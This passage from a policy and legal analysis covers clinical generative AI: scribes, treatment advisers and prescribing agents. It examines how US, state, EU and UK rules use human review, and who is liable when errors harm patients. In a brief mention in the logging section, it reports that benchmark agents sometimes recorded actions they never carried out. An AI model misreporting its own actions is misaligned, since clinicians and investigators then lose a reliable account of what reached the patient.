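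A scribe fits these exclusions imperfectly, because other clinicians will use its notes to treat the patient. The FDA noted in its 2024 paper that a fabricated diagnosis also makes the product's intended use harder to determine. The August 2026 discussion paper suggests that documentation agents may not be devices, but Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which generative functions are devices. Although the FDA has not ruled on scribes in general, companies sell them without device review, largely because both the companies and the FDA treat note-writing as clerical.

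Message drafts are harder to classify. Suppose the woman with heart failure asks whether to take an extra water pill, and software drafts "Yes, take one more tablet tonight." If the draft goes straight to her, the software is recommending treatment to a patient, which the FDA considers a device function. Sending it to a nurse instead could change its legal status, because the software would then be advising a professional. Even then, a strict reader of the guidance might object that the draft gives a specific treatment directive. A draft that tells her how to book an appointment doesn't raise this problem.

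The diuretic agent is less likely to be excluded from the definition of a device. If it changes the patient's dose by itself, it replaces the clinician's judgment, so it can't qualify for the exclusion. If it proposes 80 mg and waits for a nurse, it still recommends a specific treatment, and the nurse may have other reasonable options, such as examining the patient first. The patient's daily weights might also count as a pattern from a sensor, although the FDA accepts software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps. A nurse's approval makes the agent safer if the nurse reads the case, but the agent is probably still a device.

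Even when software is a device, a clinician doesn't have to approve every output. Patients can follow the doses from UpDoc's insulin product without anyone approving each one, because a clinician has set the plan in advance. The FDA accepted studies in which patients and clinicians showed they could safely carry out the critical tasks, including setting up the treatment plan. These studies come closer to testing the human's role than anything a company needs for software outside device law.

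#### What the exclusion encourages

Companies design products with these rules in mind. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by keeping to administrative work or following established guidelines.

For a tool that advises clinicians, keeping a professional between the software and the patient can be much cheaper than seeking authorisation. This may well be good for patients if the professional has time to think. But the company gets the legal benefit through how it designs and labels the product, while the hospital decides how many people review the output.

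At a November 2025 meeting on generative AI for mental health, a member of an FDA advisory committee asked how to prevent companies from meeting "human-in-the-loop" requirements with too few staff, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Chase Chick, whose company has licensed counsellors step in when a user may be at risk, replied that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users. He would also hold licence holders accountable when they can't keep up. The guidance on decision support has no such staffing rule.

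### State laws: a notice, a review or both

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 state bills in the first half of the year, 29 of which became law in 20 states. State lawmakers give human review quite different roles.

#### California: review replaces the notice

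California's AB 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025. When a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information, the message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. Each clinical message needs its own notice, even if the patient has had one before, but messages about appointments and bills are exempt (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, 2024).

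The law doesn't require the notice if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message before it goes out. Legislators added this exemption before passing the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which can discipline doctors who break the law.

AB 3030 therefore doesn't require anyone to review a message. A clinic may send an unreviewed reply with a notice, or a reviewed reply without one. The exemption for reviewed replies doesn't specify how long the review should take, or whether the reviewer must open the patient's record or know the patient. A nurse who skims the reply about swollen ankles for five seconds could arguably meet the requirement, just as a cardiologist who phones the patient could.

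The exemption has a reasonable basis, since a doctor who rewrites a draft has made the message their own, and patients who see the same notice on everything will soon ignore it. But its value depends on reviewers catching errors. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 reviewed replies, ten of them drafted with serious errors, and its reviewers miss two-thirds of those errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did. About seven patients would get a dangerous reply with no sign that AI had written it. The health lawyer Carolyn Metnick mentions the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to keep review from becoming a rubber stamp.

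#### Texas: review and notice

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI. They must also disclose their use of AI to patients, even when they have reviewed the records. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 and a knowing one up to $25,000, and after three violations the practitioner's regulator can suspend or revoke the licence.

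An earlier version of the bill required practitioners to review the records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed", according to a Texas Legislature summary. Before the bill passed, an amendment replaced this with review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Under the earlier wording, a doctor who signed a note without the ibuprofen might have had to explain why the review failed. Under the final wording, the doctor can answer that the review followed the board's standards. That is fairer to a doctor who checked carefully and still missed something, but it also means a doctor can meet the duty by reviewing the record properly even if the record is wrong.

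The law may also not cover scribes that only write up the visit, because its conditions apply to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations. A second law, HB 149, requires disclosure more widely. Since 1 January 2026, providers have had to tell patients in plain language when they use AI systems in treatment, by the date of the service or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*.

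#### Washington: a human must make the denial

Some states require a human decision only where a wrong answer would deprive the patient of care. Washington's SB 5395, in force since 11 June 2026, applies to health insurers. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may refuse a request as not medically necessary, and AI can't be the sole means of denying, delaying or changing care, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). As RISE describes it, the law doesn't require a human decision for approvals.

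This focuses reviewers' time on the decisions lawmakers expect to cause the most harm. For a prescribing agent, approval is often the more dangerous decision, so a similar law would instead have to require a person to approve certain drugs or dose increases.

Washington also requires annual reporting on denials in which AI played a part. This requirement comes closer than AB 3030 or SB 1188 to producing evidence about the reviewers. The reports could show whether professionals ever overrule the software, but only if insurers record both the software's suggestion and the professional's decision.

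### The European Union: oversight by design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

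Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. For those systems, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An AI agent that manages diuretics could in principle comply if a nurse watches a screen and can halt it. Article 14 demands more of a system's design than the US test for decision support does, because the overseer needs a working way to intervene as well as an explanation. But it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

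Whether a clinical tool is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends mostly on medical device law. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires such an assessment. A treatment adviser or an agent that changes doses would therefore normally be high-risk. Explaining the advice well to the clinician doesn't exempt the adviser from device law, although it can in the United States. A scribe that only documents the visit may not be a device at all. If it isn't, Article 14 of the AI Act would usually not apply to it.

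Companies don't have to comply with the Act's high-risk requirements yet. Sheppard Mullin's *Healthy AI* gives the original timetable, under which most of these requirements would have started on 2 August 2026, with later deadlines running to August 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, device makers have to control the risks of their software under the Medical Device Regulation, including the foreseeable risk that clinicians will misuse it.

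The law could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Oversight rules for clinical AI would then have to come through medical device law.

### The United Kingdom: guidance for scribes

NHS England, which runs England's health service, published guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. The guidance distinguishes software that only transcribes speech from software that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation. Software that summarises is likely to count as a medical device, and NHS England expects it to have at least class I status. The same scribe could therefore be a medical device in England but an administrative tool in the United States, even though a doctor signs the note in both countries.

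Manufacturers of Class I software declare that it meets the rules, and no outside body checks. The NHS's clinical safety standards also require both the supplier and the organisation that installs the scribe to identify hazards, such as a drug missing from the note, and record how they will control them. Under the guidance, clinicians should also check the scribe's output, and organisations should keep monitoring the scribe in use. A hospital that lists "the doctor will check the note" as its control for omissions ought to have some evidence that doctors find them, but the guidance doesn't specify what share of omissions they must find.

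Broader rules are under review. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. From December 2025 to February 2026 the commission called for evidence on questions including how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. The MHRA planned to publish the framework in 2026.

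### Three tools compared

For a prescribing agent, older laws about who may prescribe can matter more than any AI rule. EU medicines law defines a prescription as a document issued by a qualified professional, and UK law reserves prescription-only medicines for authorised practitioners. Utah had to waive some of its rules before Doctronic could start. The table covers these limits as well as the rules on AI and devices. It assumes that the treatment adviser gives advice only to clinicians.

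| Jurisdiction | Scribe | Treatment adviser | Prescribing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal device law | None; usually not a device | A clinician must be able to review the basis, or the software is a device | Probably a device; no general rule that someone approves each dose |
| California, AB 3030 | None for notes | None for advice to clinicians | A provider reads each clinical message first, or the patient gets a notice |
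| Texas, SB 1188 | Unclear if the tool only writes notes | Practitioner reviews AI-created records and tells patients | Same duties; no provision for an agent acting without a practitioner |
| European Union | Usually none under the AI Act | From August 2028, people must be able to oversee and override it | Same, and a qualified professional issues the prescription |
| United Kingdom | Clinician checks the output, under NHS England's guidance | No general rule on reviewing each output | An authorised practitioner issues the prescription |

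## Who answers for an error

Suppose the woman with heart failure ends up in hospital with permanently damaged kidneys. Who owes her compensation depends on how the error reached her, and it could have done so in three ways:

1. **A signed note.** The scribe's draft lists an allergy to spironolactone, a heart failure drug that nobody mentioned during the visit, and the cardiologist signs it. A month later a second doctor wants to prescribe spironolactone, sees the allergy and raises her furosemide instead. She becomes badly dehydrated.
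2. **An approved dose.** An agent misreads her 40 mg of furosemide as 80 mg and proposes doubling it to 160 mg. A nurse approves the change within seconds.
3. **An unreviewed renewal.** Her cardiologist has stopped the furosemide after a bad kidney test, but the pharmacy network still lists the prescription as active. An agent renews it and no clinician looks at the case.

### What she would have to prove

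In the United States, a patient who sues for *malpractice* has to prove that a clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the *standard of care*, and so caused her injury. The standard is what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done, and both sides usually call expert witnesses to describe it.

| | Likely defendants | Hardest point to prove | Records she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
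| Signed note | Cardiologist, second doctor, their employers | That the false allergy led to the injury | Recording, first draft, signed note, second doctor's notes |
| Approved dose | Nurse, hospital, developer | That a careful nurse would have refused | What the nurse saw, and for how long |
| Unreviewed renewal | Named prescriber, company | That somebody was careless | The agent's full log, its rules and its test results |

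In the case of the signed note, the cardiologist could argue that most careful doctors would have missed the allergy too, and cite the experiments in which reviewers missed most planted errors. This defense might succeed, but courts can find a common practice careless. The patient would then have to show that spironolactone would probably have spared her kidneys, which in most courts means a chance above 50%. If it would have protected only 40 in 100 such patients, she would lose in many states, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance.

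The approved dose is a simpler case because the overdose leads directly to the dehydration. The nurse's lawyer could blame automation bias, explaining that people who approve hundreds of sound proposals stop looking closely, but this may not do much to excuse the lapse. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, argues in Payne (2024), *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, that courts will mainly ask whether the clinician departed from the standard of care and caused harm.

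No clinician made a careless decision about her in the unreviewed renewal. She would have to show that someone was careless earlier, such as the doctor who approved the agent's protocol or the company that let the agent renew drugs without seeing kidney tests. That takes experts on software as well as medicine, and few lawyers will pay for them unless the injury is severe.

She could also complain to a licensing board. A board can discipline a doctor even if no patient was harmed, but it can't award her money.

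### The hospital and the developer

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so a patient harmed by a careless nurse can sue the hospital without proving that its managers did anything wrong. This rule, called *vicarious liability*, doesn't fit an AI agent well because the law doesn't treat software as an employee. No court has settled whether a hospital is liable for an agent's mistake as it would be for a nurse's.

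The hospital itself can also be negligent. She might show that it bought the agent without testing it, ignored a rise in errors after an update, or gave the nurse 240 proposals to check in a shift. Cohen would place some liability on hospitals that buy or install AI badly. A negligence claim against the hospital fits the second version well, because the hospital decided how much time the nurse had.

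A patient can sue the developer under *product liability* law. In many states a developer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but US courts have often treated software as a service or as information, in which case the patient would have to prove negligence. The developer can also argue that it warned the clinician to check every output. Federal law blocks many claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, premarket approval, though usually not over devices cleared through the 510(k) process, such as UpDoc's insulin calculator.

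Courts have let some claims over software go ahead. In Lowe v. Cerner (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the family argued that the design of the hospital's ordering software had led to less oxygen monitoring than the surgeon intended. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software's maker without deciding whether the design was defective. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed. Neither case involved clinical AI, but both weaken the argument that software can never be a product.

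### What courts and mock jurors have decided

No US court appears to have ruled on who is liable when a clinician signs an AI-written error or when an agent acts alone. Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts hadn't worked out the company's share of responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). In September the lawyer James Hennessy found too little case law on agents to predict the outcome, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026).

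One lawsuit over an AI scribe resembles the first version. In a proposed class action filed in November 2025, a patient alleged that Sharp HealthCare in San Diego recorded a visit without consent and that the note falsely documented that the patient had agreed. The claim is about privacy, not injury, but the case could show how a court treats an invented sentence in a signed note.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after AI had advised on a drug dose. Participants were more lenient if the doctor had accepted advice to give the standard dose, but showed no similar leniency if the doctor had rejected advice to give an unusual dose.

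Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if AI had flagged the bleed, 50% if the AI had missed it too, and 56% if the radiologist hadn't used AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported a similar finding this November.

The participants read short descriptions online, without hearing experts or deliberating as a jury would, and they judged cases involving AI advice, not AI-drafted notes or AI agents. If real juries behave the same way, clinicians will have a reason to agree with AI even when they think it is wrong. A reviewer who correctly dismisses hundreds of false alarms will eventually dismiss a real one, and the jury will hear mainly about that one. Bernstein and colleagues found that participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI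 raised false alarms, so a hospital that measures its AI's false alarm rate can help its clinicians in court.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a hospital and a supplier doesn't normally stop a patient from suing either one, but it can decide who pays in the end. An *indemnification clause* requires one side to cover the other's losses, and a cap limits what one side can recover from the other. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay $4 million for an injury that was half the software's fault. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, or $600,000, the hospital bears the other $3.4 million.

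The AMA's October framework challenged clauses like these, and hospitals are resisting too. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and answer for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Anderson said the health system is responsible for now.

Suppliers can also keep disputes out of court. Under Abridge's *Clinician Terms of Use Agreement*, clinicians agree to settle most disputes with the company through binding arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind later courts, so these clauses are one reason the law may stay unclear.

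Malpractice insurance covers clinicians for their professional work, but an ordinary policy may not cover an agent acting alone. Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, a May 2026 post from a company that sells such insurance, raises the question of which doctors are "already in the crosshairs". Mello was less alarmed in June, seeing little evidence of many such claims. Some insurers of general business risks have become more cautious, and since January 2026 Verisk's standard policy wording, which many US insurers use, has included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A hospital could therefore find that neither policy covers a faulty agent, because its malpractice insurer treats the agent as a product and its general insurer excludes harm from AI.

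### Utah's liability terms

Utah's agreement with Doctronic was written for the third version. Under the text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, patients keep all their legal remedies against the company, and Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining its system. Doctronic also holds the office and the state's licensing division harmless, so it would bear the cost if a patient brought a claim against either of them over the pilot.

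But patients also had to accept Doctronic's own terms of service, which took back much of this protection. In its May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to several clauses. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now treat renewals differently:

| | Terms the office objected to | Revised terms for renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Each renewal is the practice of medicine by a named physician |
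| Doctor–patient relationship | None | With the named physician, who may never review the case |
| Limit on damages | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The limits of the insurance covering the service |

The revised terms are much better for patients, but they give no figure for the new limit. If the insurance paid at most $5 million in total and one fault injured 200 patients, they would get $25,000 each on average. Patients also have to bring their claims individually, in arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. They can also opt out of the ban on class actions, but opting out of arbitration alone doesn't lift that ban. An agent can repeat one fault across many patients, and those who miss the deadline can't sue together even if their individual claims are too small to interest a lawyer. A court might refuse to enforce some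 of these limits, and the terms preserve any liability that the law doesn't allow a company to limit.

The office's current rules require companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI before they enrol a patient. Doctronic has a policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). Anderson sees this as a sign that technology companies may accept shared liability. Doctronic also can't avoid liability under Utah's consumer protection law by blaming its software, as Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) explains. But that law covers matters such as deceptive statements and doesn't determine who committed malpractice.

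In the signed agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor who only lends a name to the renewals and never deals with the patient. Yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures the public that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order and that licensing standards are "untouched". A patient could sue the doctor, but a court would have to decide what reasonable care means for a doctor whose job is to be named on prescriptions that software issues.

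### What changes in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the injury. The directive covers an AI scribe even if the scribe isn't a medical device.

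The directive also makes those points easier to prove. If a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

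Three other rules help the patient. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce a developer's liability to the patient, so the scribe's maker couldn't escape liability by showing that the cardiologist should have caught the allergy. The maker can't exclude this liability by contract. It is also responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

The patient could still lose, because one mistake doesn't necessarily make a scribe defective, and its maker might argue that nobody could expect a perfect draft. In most member states the maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of unpredictable models will presumably try this defence. Claims against the doctor or hospital still depend on national law, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability.

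### Should the person who signs take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. The nurse who approved 160 mg fits this description. She didn't build the agent, decide how the screen displayed the old dose or set the length of her queue. Blaming her also does little to prevent the next overdose, since the developer could fix for every patient an error that she can only catch for one. The AMA argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

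The best argument for holding the reviewer responsible is that a reviewer who can't be blamed has less reason to read. A clear duty also gives a nurse grounds to refuse an impossible queue, and it lets the patient sue without first investigating a software company. But the duty works only if the reviewer has the time and information to carry it out, and those are mostly up to the hospital. It would be reasonable to hold the nurse responsible for approving a dose without looking, and the hospital responsible for giving her ten seconds to do a check that takes two minutes.

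*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA asked for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients "despite physicians using the tools as intended". The AMA also wants organisations to answer for errors caused by products they require clinicians to use. The first proposal may protect doctors less than it seems to, because scribe makers intend doctors to check each draft. A cardiologist who signed a draft containing a false allergy without reading it arguably didn't use the tool as intended.

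There are broader alternatives to blaming individuals:

- **Enterprise liability** makes the organisation that provides the care answer for its clinicians and its tools. Patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs already sue the federal government, not the doctor it employs. This suits hospitals, which choose the software and the staffing, but a small clinic could be ruined by one claim over a product it had no means of testing.
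- **Developer liability** puts the cost on the company that can correct the fault everywhere. It is less fair when the hospital caused the problem, for instance by switching off a check or using the agent for patients it wasn't designed for.
- **No-fault compensation** pays injured patients from a fund without asking who was careless. New Zealand does this for injuries from treatment and mostly bars lawsuits over them. Patients wouldn't have to take a model apart in court, but they would still have to show that treatment caused the injury, which is the difficult part of the false-allergy case. A fund also gives nobody a reason to improve unless it charges more to those who cause more harm.

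Enterprise liability seems the best fit for the first two versions, provided the hospital can recover damages from the developer when the software was at fault. For the unreviewed renewal, the company is in effect the provider of care, so it should bear the main responsibility and have enough insurance to meet it. No-fault compensation makes most sense for injuries where even a good investigation can't find the cause.

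### Logs an investigator could use

All of these routes, including a fund that charges by fault, need someone to reconstruct what happened. For the overdose, an investigator would want to answer these questions:

| Question | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Which software acted? | Versions of the model, instructions and rules in use that day |
| What did it know? | The patient's messages, and the record as it stood at that moment |
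| What did it do? | Every search, order, cancellation and message, with the time |
| Which checks ran? | Each rule's result, and any check that failed or that someone switched off |
| What did the nurse do? | The screen she saw, what she opened, her edits, and when she approved |
| What reached the patient? | Confirmation from the pharmacy and the message as sent |

The log has to store the AI's outputs, because nobody can reliably recreate them later. A generative model can answer the same request differently, and the supplier may have retired the version that produced them. An investigator also needs the order system's record, not only the agent's account, because agents in PhysicianBench sometimes wrote down an action but never placed the order.

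A detailed log can count for or against the reviewer. An approval after four seconds looks careless, but the log may also show that the screen displayed 80 mg as the current dose, which made the error harder for the nurse to notice. The log can also show that a hospital routinely gave its nurses four seconds per case. Some hospitals may be tempted to keep fewer records for that reason, and a rule on what they must store would remove that choice.

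The records also need to last long enough to be useful in a dispute. The EU's AI Act will generally require hospitals that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. But a patient has three years to bring a product liability claim after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. A clinic that deletes its recordings soon after the doctor signs the note could destroy the only proof that nobody mentioned an allergy. Keeping every recording for years creates a privacy risk, so a clinic might keep the transcript and first draft, and preserve the recording once a patient disputes the note.

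Finally, the patient must be able to get the log. Doctronic promised Utah that it would record every decision point and make these records "available for review", but the agreement doesn't specify who may review them. It also exempts the company's AI from the state telehealth rule that providers must generate medical records and make them available to patients. Federal privacy law may still entitle the patient to some of the records. If she has to bring a claim to get the rest, she may have to decide whether to sue before she can find out that the agent never saw her kidney test.
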